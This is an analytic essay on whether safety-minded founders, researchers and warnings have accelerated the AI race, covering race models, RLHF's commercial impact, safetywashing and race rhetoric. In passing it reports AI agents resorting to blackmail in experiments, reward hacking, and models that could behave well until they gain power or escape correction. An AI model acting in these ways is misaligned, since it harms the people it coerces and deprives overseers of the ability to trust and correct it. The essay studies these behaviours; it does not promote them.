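Every team wants to avoid a disaster, but each still has a reason to cut corners. Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If all the teams choose the same safety level, s, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is (ε/μ) × s × e. The expected loss is ε/n, because the extra danger matters only if the team would have won anyway. The teams keep lowering their safety until the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1.

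With more teams, each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by being reckless. When μ and e are both 1, two teams settle on a safety level of 0.5 and cause a disaster 50% of the time, while five teams settle on 0.2 and cause one 80% of the time.

The table gives the chance of disaster that follows from the model's formulas when μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
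|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams make a disaster more likely in all of these cases except when capability matters far more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

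Someone who starts an AI company because he fears a rival's victory, as Musk feared DeepMind's, has a very high level of enmity (e). In the model, his arrival raises the risk in two ways, by adding a team and by adding one that is strongly averse to losing. Armstrong and colleagues instead recommend encouraging teams to merge and build trust.

However, the model leaves out the main reason for entering. All its teams have the same values, so none can be more careful on principle, and nothing in the model corresponds to the term q(r_o − r_s). The model is therefore better evidence about the harm from adding a competitor than about the benefit of adding a careful competitor.

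The model's most surprising result is that the race is safer when teams don't know how capable they and their rivals are. When everyone knows, a team far in front can take full precautions without losing its lead, but a team only just ahead cannot. If this were true of real laboratories, evaluators who publish test scores could make the race more dangerous by showing companies how close their rivals are.

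Later work casts doubt on that. *Information in Risky Technology Races* concludes that public knowledge of capabilities seems beneficial, at least in the early, uncertain stages. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states competing over a dangerous military technology and finds that information has two opposing effects, because a state may discover that its rival is far away or close. There is no general reason to expect published scores to make a race safer or more dangerous.

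### What a lead is worth

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models the competition for staff and money, which Armstrong and colleagues leave out, by dividing a fixed pool of resources among firms. Splitting the pool among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed and makes disaster more likely when AGI arrives. The paper also finds that a cautious public developer can improve the outcome by entering, at least under some conditions. But none of the five laboratories is public, and all have had to satisfy investors or a parent company.

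If a careful laboratory reaches the front, it has to use its lead to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes how this could work in a race between two firms. The firm behind always runs at full speed. The leader runs until it is a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. The lead gives safety research only as much time as the rival needs to close the gap, so a laboratory that is always a few weeks ahead can pause for only a few weeks.

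Gan finds that one laboratory's restraint accomplishes much less than a rule for all of them. In his model, a shared limit on the computing that three racing laboratories devote to capability research lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 69 and cuts the risk from 75% to 4.1%. If only one laboratory obeys the limit, its rivals slow down only partially. Requiring every laboratory to spend a quarter of its computing on safety, with no limit on speed, still leaves the risk at 53.6%.

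The exact figures depend on Gan's assumptions, but if agreement among developers can reduce risk far more than any single developer's good behaviour, an entrant that makes agreement even slightly less likely may add more risk than it removes by leading. The break-even formula has no separate term for this effect, so it would have to appear as a negative i or a larger D.

### When developers spend safety on speed

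A careful entrant might still reduce the danger by discovering better safety methods and giving them away. In 2022, Robert Trager and four co-authors modeled how competing developers would respond to receiving such methods. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains the model.

Each developer must trade safety against performance, because more powerful systems are riskier, and it chooses the combination it prefers. Suppose a system that scores 100 on some measure of performance carries a 10% risk, and a safety breakthrough cuts that risk to 5%. The developer could keep the score at 100 and have the lower risk, or raise the score to 130 and return to a 10% risk. If its rivals are about to raise their scores to 130, it will be tempted to do the same.

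Economists call this risk compensation. It also happens with seatbelts and bicycle helmets, where it usually cancels only part of the benefit. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the web app with Trager, argues that competition in AI can cancel all of it, leaving systems as risky as they were before the breakthrough.

The model can also produce a net increase in risk, but only if the breakthrough helps at every level of performance and a particular mathematical rule decides who wins the competition. The group considers this highly unlikely in practice. The model is therefore much better support for the claim that safety research can be wasted than for the claim that it makes AI more dangerous.

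A safety breakthrough may reduce risk most among careless developers. A company that already builds the most powerful system it can, regardless of risk, cannot trade extra safety for more performance, so the risk falls. A fairly careful company has been limiting performance for safety's sake, and a small safety improvement may encourage it to relax those limits. For such companies, only a large improvement is certain to reduce risk. The model omits the possibility that a safety discovery also leads to more powerful systems, which would allow even careless companies to trade the added safety for performance.

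Risk compensation makes i smaller in the break-even formula. If an entrant publishes a method that could halve its rivals' risk, the actual reduction may be much smaller once the rivals respond by taking more risks.

### Safeguards that only careful firms adopt

A related argument holds that safety research can put the most reckless developers in the lead. Without regulation, safeguards are optional, so only careful firms adopt them. Each new safeguard slows those firms down and leaves them further behind the reckless ones. The reckless firms' better models then attract more investment and help to build the next models, which extends their lead.

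Many people in the industry accept the first part of this. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in 2026 saying that no laboratory could realistically slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts, describes the same incentive against slowing down for safety, because the developer bears the burden while the benefit goes to society at large.

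In the first example, the entrant had a 30% chance of leading and would lower the risk from 20% to 10% if it led, which reduced total risk by 3 percentage points. Suppose a new safeguard cuts the entrant's risk to 8% but slows it down, so its chance of leading falls to 20%. By the same formula, the reduction is now 0.2 × 12, or 2.4 points, so total risk is higher with the safeguard than without it. To break even, the safeguard would have to cut the entrant's risk to 5%.

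The result changes if rivals adopt even a weak version of the safeguard. If it lowers their risk by one point, that adds 0.8 points and brings the total to 3.2, slightly better than before. Safeguards that take few resources also avoid the problem, because they barely affect who leads. The argument is strong against resource-intensive precautions that nobody else will copy, but it gives little reason to oppose safety research in general.

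The prediction that careful firms will fall steadily behind has not come true so far. Anthropic has presented itself as the careful company for five years and has stayed at the frontier. This is only mild evidence against the argument behind the prediction, since a company could also keep up by avoiding the safeguards that would slow it most. Laboratories have sometimes loosened demanding commitments when competition grew, which helps a firm keep its position but removes part of its reason for competing.

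Regulation would change the incentives by making reckless firms pay for safeguards too. But lawmakers can require only safeguards that exist, so somebody has to invent them first. This is a reason to keep funding research, though people who accept the uneven-adoption argument often conclude that safety advocates should spend more on lobbying and less on research.

### An experiment on falling behind

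These models all assume that people respond to competition in a particular way. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this assumption with human players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, whose average age was 28. About 44% were South African and 11% Polish.

The players competed in pairs, each in the role of a technology company. In every round they chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won a prize worth £2.

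A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose all the earnings from the race. The risk was greater the more often the player had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time both when the maximum risk was 60% and when it was 90%. In the 10% group, which the researchers added after seeing the early results, the figure was 64%. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%. They had also predicted that players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, would influence how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction.

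The clearest other pattern was imitation. In the most detailed analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe rose by about 80% if the opponent had just chosen it, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%. In the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, the effect was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057, against the usual threshold of 0.05).

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is more fragile. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was barely significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another that left out the player's first move (p = 0.113). After a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect reversed, and players who were ahead were more likely to choose it again.

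The rules may also explain part of the effect. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could choose Unsafe at no risk and collect the higher payments. A company that caused an AI catastrophe would harm everyone, including itself, whether or not it was winning. Every group faced a competitor, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without one. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their game is short and stylised, that it leaves out harm to others, and that the patterns they found afterwards do not establish causes.

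If the imitation effect is real, rivals may hurry when a new laboratory hurries and take more care when it is visibly careful, since players were also more likely to choose Safe after a Safe move. But if falling behind encourages recklessness, which is uncertain, a careful entrant that takes the lead could make its rivals more reckless.

### The founder with the highest estimate

Nobody can measure most of the terms in the formula, so founders have to guess, and those with the most favourable guesses are the most likely to act. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It arises when several people share a goal, any one of them can act alone, and the action affects them all. The paper gives the example of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think the discovery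 is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

Suppose that starting another AI laboratory would increase the risk, and that ten careful, well-meaning groups are each considering it. Each group has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. If their judgements are independent, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%.

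The real figure depends on how independent the groups are. Many of the people who founded AI laboratories knew one another and had read the same arguments. If all ten groups relied on a single shared judgement, the chance of a mistake would fall back to 10%, but all ten would make it. The curse also applies only if founding a laboratory is a mistake. If a careful laboratory would reduce the risk, having ten potential founders makes it more likely that someone will start one.

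Bostrom and his colleagues suggest that people in this position should defer to the group to some extent, for example by sharing what they know or acting only if most of the others agree. For a founder, that would mean asking why others with the same fears decided against starting a laboratory. Their reasons are easy to miss because people who decide not to found a company rarely announce it.

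## Safety research that makes AI more capable or easier to sell

A language model that ignores its instructions is hard to control and hard to sell. Training it to do what people ask helps with both problems, so safety researchers who succeed at this also improve the product. Customers pay more for it, investors notice the revenue, and the developer can afford to train a larger model. Safety research can therefore bring dangerous systems closer even when none of the researchers want that.

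A safety researcher can add to the race by publishing a paper describing a new method, without having to raise money and hire staff as a founder would. Rivals who copy the method may make their systems safer, which counts in favour of the research in the break-even formula (as part of i). If they also earn money from the method and spend it on faster progress, that counts against the research (as part of D). The best-documented example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped turn raw language models into useful assistants.

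### Learning from comparisons

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). They included Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, and Shane Legg, the DeepMind founder who had called AI the century's greatest risk. The paper begins with a weakness of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high score. An Atari game supplies its own score, but it is unclear how to write one for scrambling an egg. A system trained on a rough substitute may earn a high score without doing what its designers wanted. The researchers connected this problem to the fear that AI systems would pursue objectives that conflict with human values.

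They replaced the written score with human judgement, in a repeating loop:

1. The system acts, and the software selects pairs of video clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long.
2. A person watches each pair and chooses the better clip.
3. A second neural network, usually called a reward model, learns to predict those choices. The first system then trains to earn high marks from the reward model.

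The reward model gives each clip a total number of points. If two clips have totals of a and b, the predicted chance that a person will prefer the first is:

e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Equal totals give a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people made. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other.

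People had to judge less than 1% of the system's behaviour because the reward model scored the rest. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which would be hard to score with a formula. Christiano and colleagues wrote that solving the problem of unclear goals would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL", so they knew from the start that the method could make AI more useful as well as safer.

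### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

Christiano wanted to try the method on language models next, because he thought they were the most important systems for studying alignment. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in 2017, started a team that completed its first such language-model project in 2019. Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind, and some of the team began to prepare RLHF for OpenAI's products.

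By then OpenAI had GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). It had learned to continue text from the internet, so it often failed to do what a user asked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described OpenAI's remedy, InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked different answers to the same prompts, and OpenAI used the rankings to train the model further with RLHF.

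The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The test measured which answers people liked on the kinds of prompts OpenAI's customers wrote, not how much each model knew. RLHF lowered GPT-3's scores on some standard language tests, but the team recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of the original training.

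The improvement also took little computing. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT used less than 2% of the computing needed to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models.

Some of the gains were in safety. On tasks that required using only the text provided, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic answers when asked to be respectful. But when told to be as biased as possible, it was more toxic than GPT-3 because it followed instructions better. Ouyang and colleagues warned that this ability also makes models easier to misuse.

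They also counted RLHF's low "alignment tax" as good news. An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up to make a model behave, and developers may reject a method if the tax is high. But careless companies were likely to adopt RLHF because it sacrificed little performance and users liked it, and those same qualities made it a good investment for them. It would have been hard to invent a version that spread as widely but had no commercial value.

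In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot it had trained with RLHF. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January and said they could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster.

### How much RLHF mattered

In early 2023 Christiano, who had left OpenAI two years before, defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that the simplest plausible way to align powerful AI is for people, perhaps with help from other AI systems, to judge its actions and train it on those judgements. This could fail if people can't judge difficult work, or if an AI behaves well until it is too late to correct it. But he thought researchers would learn more about such failures by building a basic version than by arguing about it. Before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought training AI on expensive human judgements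 was impractical, so they took little interest in the harder problems that would follow.

RLHF was also a step towards more ambitious methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue with each other and a person decides who is right. Debate needs much of the same machinery as RLHF.

Christiano thought the harm from RLHF was small. He wrote that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have developed RLHF themselves once it became valuable enough. He also thought that holding RLHF back would have led people to underestimate AI, so progress would have been slower at first and more abrupt later. He guessed that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

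Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found this hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT's success. He saw RLHF as almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. It had let OpenAI stop the chatbot from saying offensive things, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as an extra $10 billion of investment, and he attributed most of that effect to RLHF. Anthropic was the only other laboratory he knew of with its own RLHF system, and it employed many of the same people.

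Christiano replied that ChatGPT had succeeded because it was a conversational assistant anyone could easily use, and because people had not noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3. He expected that training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. The two disagreed less about ChatGPT's overall effect than it had seemed. Habryka was thinking of total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and Christiano said he would probably accept that ChatGPT had added 2% to 5% to that. They still disagreed about how much of the increase came from RLHF.

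Two of OpenAI's earlier models provide a rough test of how much RLHF helps. text-davinci-002 learned by imitating answers that people rated highly, while its successor, text-davinci-003, used RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the successor was only modestly better. However, OpenAI may also have changed the training data, and average performance on ordinary tasks is weak evidence of how a chatbot behaves when users try to provoke it.

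Habryka pointed to Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, which became notorious for hostile replies. He believed that Microsoft had used the next best method after RLHF, and that the result was not fit to sell. But he was relying on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney, and others blamed poor training data. RLHF clearly made models more attractive to customers, but we cannot tell from these comparisons how much of ChatGPT's success was due to it.

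Another commenter argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers achieved nothing by doing it first, and if companies wouldn't have, the researchers did harm. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This is a fair reply, but timing matters for the harm too. If an early start helped safety researchers, it may also have helped the companies.

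### Scaling laws and GPT-3

Christiano thought critics had a better argument about the role safety-motivated researchers played in training large language models. Remmelt Ellen, who also catalogued the laboratories' early funding, makes this argument at length. He says the group of OpenAI researchers who went on to found and lead Anthropic acted in effect as "moderate accelerationists", because they sped up AI development and gave flawed safety reasons for it.

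Much of his evidence comes from the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI. Amodei wanted to try human feedback on something more realistic than simulated robots. He told Hao in 2019 that he needed a language model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". OpenAI's first GPT model was too limited, so he and other safety researchers worked with its creator, Alec Radford, to train larger ones.

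In January 2020, Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish, who all later co-founded Anthropic, published a paper with several colleagues on scaling laws. These equations predict how a language model improves as it gets more parameters, data and computing. For example, if data and computing are plentiful, a model with ten times as many parameters has about 16% less prediction error. A company could use the equations to estimate the gain from a larger model before paying to train it.

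GPT-3 came out later that year. Microsoft was about to give OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs, and Amodei wanted to use all of them to train one model. At the time, people considered a model large if it needed a few dozen GPUs. Some colleagues argued that scaling up gradually would be more measured and scientific. According to Hao, Amodei wanted to scale up as fast as possible but delay the release so that OpenAI had time to make the model safe before competitors caught up.

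Amodei had a large say in GPT-3's size but much less in what OpenAI did with it. OpenAI opened the model to outside developers in June 2020, and Ellen writes that Amodei apparently felt Altman had misled him. Rivals also noticed GPT-3, and DeepMind put more resources into language models, as Irving had urged in a memo soon after he arrived from OpenAI. Researchers at Google and Meta asked for similar projects, but their leaders did not fully commit until after ChatGPT came out.

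Ellen uses this hesitation to argue that rapid scaling was not inevitable, since even Google was slow to copy GPT, whose transformer design its own researchers had invented. It also suggests that publishing GPT-3 sped up rivals less than the later success of a product did. How soon someone else would have built such a product has to be estimated separately.

Another defence of early scaling was that it avoided a "hardware overhang". Chips keep getting better whether or not anyone trains large models on them. If developers waited, they might later scale up suddenly, with less time to notice problems. Christiano has said that this effect seems real in hindsight, and he guessed that avoiding it was worth more than all the extra safety work that slower progress would have allowed.

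Ellen replies that buying chips encourages manufacturers to make more of them, so early scaling adds to the supply it was meant to use up. Nvidia expanded production as demand from AI companies grew, and when chips became scarce, Altman sought huge investments in new factories. The overhang argument works best if AI companies have little influence on how many chips exist, which has become much harder to believe.

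Ellen acknowledges that his account is one-sided. He concentrates on eight people and grants that the safety community did not build GPT alone. Ilya Sutskever officially directed the scaling work, and Radford and Altman also pushed it forward. A reply to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* pointed out that Radford's original idea of pretraining a transformer on large amounts of text had no connection to alignment. Ellen also gives almost no weight to Anthropic's technical safety research, because he doubts that anyone can control AGI well enough for the research to succeed. Readers who think such research is valuable will weigh the harms differently.

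These caveats reduce the safety researchers' share of responsibility for GPT-3, but they do not explain away Hao's report that Amodei argued for the fastest option when some of his colleagues wanted a slower one.

The same kind of work may matter less today. Around 2020, few machine-learning researchers took AGI seriously, so people worried about safety did a large share of the work aimed at building it. Most of the industry is now trying to build it, so one more safety researcher probably speeds up progress less. A critic of this argument replied online that people who think independently about advanced AI still speed it up, because they work out what to build next and others follow. The critic said that Anthropic, for example, took recursive self-improvement more seriously than its rivals, which helped it catch up.

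### When a safety score measures size

Larger models tend to give more helpful answers, and a developer can present that improvement as progress in safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tried to measure how easily this could happen.

The researchers first ranked 26 chat models by general ability, using scores from twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They combined the scores using principal component analysis, which finds the weighting that best separates the models. The combined score captured about 71% of the variation in the test scores. The researchers then ranked the models on safety tests and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 100% would mean that the models came in the same order on both, and zero would mean that the rankings were unrelated.

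| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench (80 conversational questions) and general ability | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena (users vote between two anonymous models) and general ability | 62.1% |
| Tests of general ability with one another, on average | 67.5% |
| Mathematics scores on two American college entrance exams | 81.5% |

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are common tests of alignment with human preferences, but their scores correlated with general ability about as closely as scores on ability tests correlate with one another. They also correlated with the amount of computing used in training, at 79.8% and 61.5% respectively. A company could therefore raise its scores on both tests by training a bigger model, without discovering anything about safety. Ren and colleagues found that many other safety tests also correlated highly with general ability, and recommended that the creators of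 new safety tests report this correlation.

The correlations do not show that alignment research made the models more capable, because larger models may do better on both kinds of test. Higher scores can still reflect a real benefit, since a model that understands requests is less likely to cause accidents. But Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench measure whether people like a model's answers, and a model that planned to misbehave once it had more power could do well on both. Better scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that a laboratory's safety research has made up for any time lost because of it.

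### Tests as targets and advertisements

Safety researchers also build ability tests, partly to find out when models become dangerous. These tests could speed up development if companies train models to do well on them, or if rising scores attract money. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, led the teams that built two such tests, MMLU and MATH. Ren and colleagues, who include Hendrycks, used both among their twelve ability tests. For years, companies quoted MMLU scores when they announced new models.

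In 2024 Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, with funding from OpenAI. Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks AI progress and has received money from Open Philanthropy. OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and agreed verbally not to train on them. Even without training on a test, a developer can use it to learn which of its methods work best.

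The evaluator METR faces a similar complaint about its time horizons. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software. A model has a one-hour horizon if it succeeds on about half of the tasks that take those people an hour. In 2025 METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

In the same online exchange about safety researchers and AGI, the critic said that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, underestimates how much METR contributes to speeding up AI. Barnes herself had predicted in 2021 that safety researchers would speed up AI quite a bit.

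The time horizon probably matters little as a training target, because companies already want to sell AI agents that can work on software for hours without help, and they have other coding tests to train against. It may do more to attract investment, because METR's chart reduces many scores to a single rising line that investors can easily extend into the future. But legislators can read the same line as a warning, and without it both groups would depend more on what the companies say about themselves. Nobody has measured how much investment or caution the chart has produced, so the complaint against METR is plausible but unproven.

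### Whether safety research needs the frontier

Jared Kaplan's argument that safety research needs frontier models is also Anthropic's official position. According to this argument, some dangers appear only in advanced models, and some safety methods work only on them. In a 2023 statement of its core views, Anthropic called the need for frontier models in safety research a major reason for its existence. The same year, Altman called the separation of safety from capabilities a "false dichotomy" and said OpenAI had done its best safety work with its most capable models.

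The history of RLHF gives some support to each side. Christiano and colleagues first demonstrated the method on Atari games and simulated robots, long before GPT-3. But Christiano expected more ambitious methods, such as debate, to give interesting results on fairly small language models, and later said he had underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about 100.

A 2026 analysis tested the claim more broadly, using 521 AI safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, assessed how much the main result of each depended on frontier models. It produced an assessment for 477 of the papers and posts, including 96 that other researchers had cited especially often for their age.

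| What the main result needed | All | Highly cited |
|---|---|---|
| No AI model, or only models behind the frontier | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| Stronger models helped but were not essential | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| Frontier models were essential | 2.7% | 7.3% |

For example, researchers defined reward hacking, in which an AI exploits flaws in its scoring, using only mathematics. Anthropic's 2025 experiments on whether AI agents would resort to blackmail included frontier models, but DeepSeek-R1, which was behind the frontier, resorted to blackmail in 79% of trials of the main scenario. By contrast, OpenAI needed o1, its most advanced reasoning model at the time, to develop deliberative alignment, in which a model reasons about written safety rules before it answers.

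The need for frontier models varied by field. None of the 43 theoretical papers needed frontier models or benefited much from them, and neither did 86.5% of the papers on interpretability, which studies the inner workings of models. Frontier models were essential most often in research on supervising AI systems that might be untrustworthy, but only for 8.9% of those papers.

The exact percentages are uncertain. The author checked ten papers by hand and gave only five the same rating as the model, though the other five ratings differed by one level on a four-level scale. The collection also omits the laboratories' unpublished research, which is probably the work most likely to need frontier models.

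A larger problem is that a model behind today's frontier can be more capable than any model from a few years ago. DeepSeek-R1 would have been the most capable language model in the world if it had appeared three years earlier. The analysis therefore suggests that researchers can do most safety work with models slightly less capable than the best available, but it cannot show that they could have done the same work if nobody had built powerful models. The share of research that needed only weaker models or none fell from 88% in 2019–2022 to 61% in 2023, after capable chat models became available. This is some evidence that progress in AI gave safety researchers more to study.

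Researchers can also work on a frontier model without building it. Of 330 papers whose type of model could be identified, only 1.8% relied entirely on a company's internal models. Nearly all the rest used models that anyone could download or pay to use. Outsiders usually cannot retrain a company's most advanced model or look inside it, so some research still depends on the developer's cooperation. But developers can grant that access, and if enough of them do, the need for safety research becomes a much weaker reason to start another frontier laboratory.

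## How warnings and a safety reputation attract people, money and governments

To train a frontier model, a company needs researchers, a great deal of money and governments that will let it go ahead. People who worry about AI may have helped laboratories get all three. Anyone who warns that a technology could end humanity is also describing an extraordinarily powerful technology, and some listeners will want to own it. A laboratory that seems to take the warnings seriously can attract staff and investors who would avoid a more reckless company, and critics may treat it more gently.

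### Warnings as advertisements

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which became the best-known book on the dangers of advanced AI. He argued that a machine able to outthink people might improve itself very quickly and pursue goals that took no account of human beings. He also argued that the first such machine might bring a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to shape the future of the world. Bostrom's own view was roughly that nobody should build one until researchers had learned to control it, but an ambitious reader could instead conclude that it was important to be first.

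Musk and Altman both read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before they started OpenAI. In August 2014 Musk recommended it on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The following February, Altman praised it in a blog post in which he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Three months later he emailed Musk to propose a new laboratory. The timing suggests the book influenced them, but they had other reasons too. Musk had invested in DeepMind before the book came out, and Altman wanted to stop Google from developing superhuman AI first.

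In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, partly because he "got many of us interested" in it. Yudkowsky had spent years urging people not to rush to build AGI, and Altman may have enjoyed the irony, so the remark is hardly a careful estimate. But it fits the wider claim that the safety community supplied many of the early researchers who took AGI seriously and helped start the labs that now lead the field.

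A defender of Yudkowsky guessed online that his help in building the field of AI safety more than offsets any effect he had on timing, and asked what use extra time is if few people are working on the problem. That argument is a good one for 2008, when almost nobody was working on it. But that was also when Yudkowsky's warnings could do the most to spread belief in AGI, because so few other people were talking about it.

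Some AI companies' recent warnings describe their own products. When Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model in 2026, it said AI could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Futurism's *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason* accuses the company of repeatedly turning its model's bad behaviour into hype. A bank might well read the Mythos announcement as both a threat and a reason to become a customer. But Anthropic gave up some sales by at first letting only selected organisations use the model. If it had kept quiet, the owners of vulnerable software would also have had less time to prepare.

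Warnings can also turn the public against AI. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that lawmakers from both American parties responded after Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Mowshowitz cites a poll in which nearly 80% of Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. He also recounts that Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went to Washington to meet one representative and ended up answering questions from about six.

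The difference may lie in what the audience already believed. In 2014 few investors or researchers expected AGI, so they were surprised by the suggestion that someone might be able to build it. By 2026 investors had heard that many times, and the public was surprised that the people building it were afraid. Warnings were therefore probably a better advertisement ten years ago than they are now. However, one pollster found that AI ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues among voters' priorities, even after Coxon's post.

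### A call for a national effort

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on an OpenAI team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, until the company fired him in April 2024. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays addressed partly to the American national security establishment.

Aschenbrenner estimated that additional computing and better algorithms together made AI training about ten times more effective every year, which would bring a ten-thousand-fold increase in four years. He thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". Companies could then, he argued, run millions of copies of an AI researcher and fit a decade of progress into a year or less. He also argued that China could steal the results because the laboratories had weak security. He concluded that the United States government would have to take charge, in an effort he compared to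 the Manhattan Project.

He argued for speed partly on safety grounds, saying that a comfortable American lead would leave room to slow down at the most dangerous moment, while a close race would not. Careful laboratories reason the same way about their rivals, and the argument has the same weakness when applied to countries, because the other side may speed up in response.

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Nobody has shown that the commission took the idea from Aschenbrenner, and comparisons with the Manhattan Project were already common. His effect on investment is easier to see. He started a fund to invest in companies that would profit from AI, and by 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion.

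### Race rhetoric about China

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge separated the risks of talking about an AI race from the risks of having one and of someone winning it. They argued that talk alone can do harm, because it makes rivals suspicious, discourages them from cooperating on safety and can push them into a real race.

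Something similar happened with missiles. In the late 1950s American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. Satellite photographs soon showed that the United States had the lead, but it still greatly expanded its missile force, and the Soviet Union then spent years catching up.

Safety-motivated leaders have also used the language of a race. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies scale up AI quickly, keep advanced chips from its adversaries, and later share the benefits with countries that agreed to cooperate. He presented this as a way to protect democracy, but an official in Beijing could reasonably read it as a plan to defeat China.

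In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that China's government was racing to build superintelligence. Its policies focused more on using AI in industry and public services. He feared that Americans who believed in the race would bring it about.

There is a serious case that the United States and China would compete over AI however people described it. They are military rivals with reason to compete over any useful technology. In 2017 China's government adopted a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek has said its goal is AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence counts against the claim that China is already in an all-out race to superintelligence, but it cannot settle whether China would pause if the United States did.

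The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* newsletter gives one reason to think a pause would slow both the United States and China: Chinese developers often copy American models through distillation, so they would have less to copy. This holds only as long as they depend on copying, and even then they could use a pause to catch up. Amodei proposes combining a slowdown with tighter controls on chips and distillation, which might preserve the American lead but would give China less reason to cooperate.

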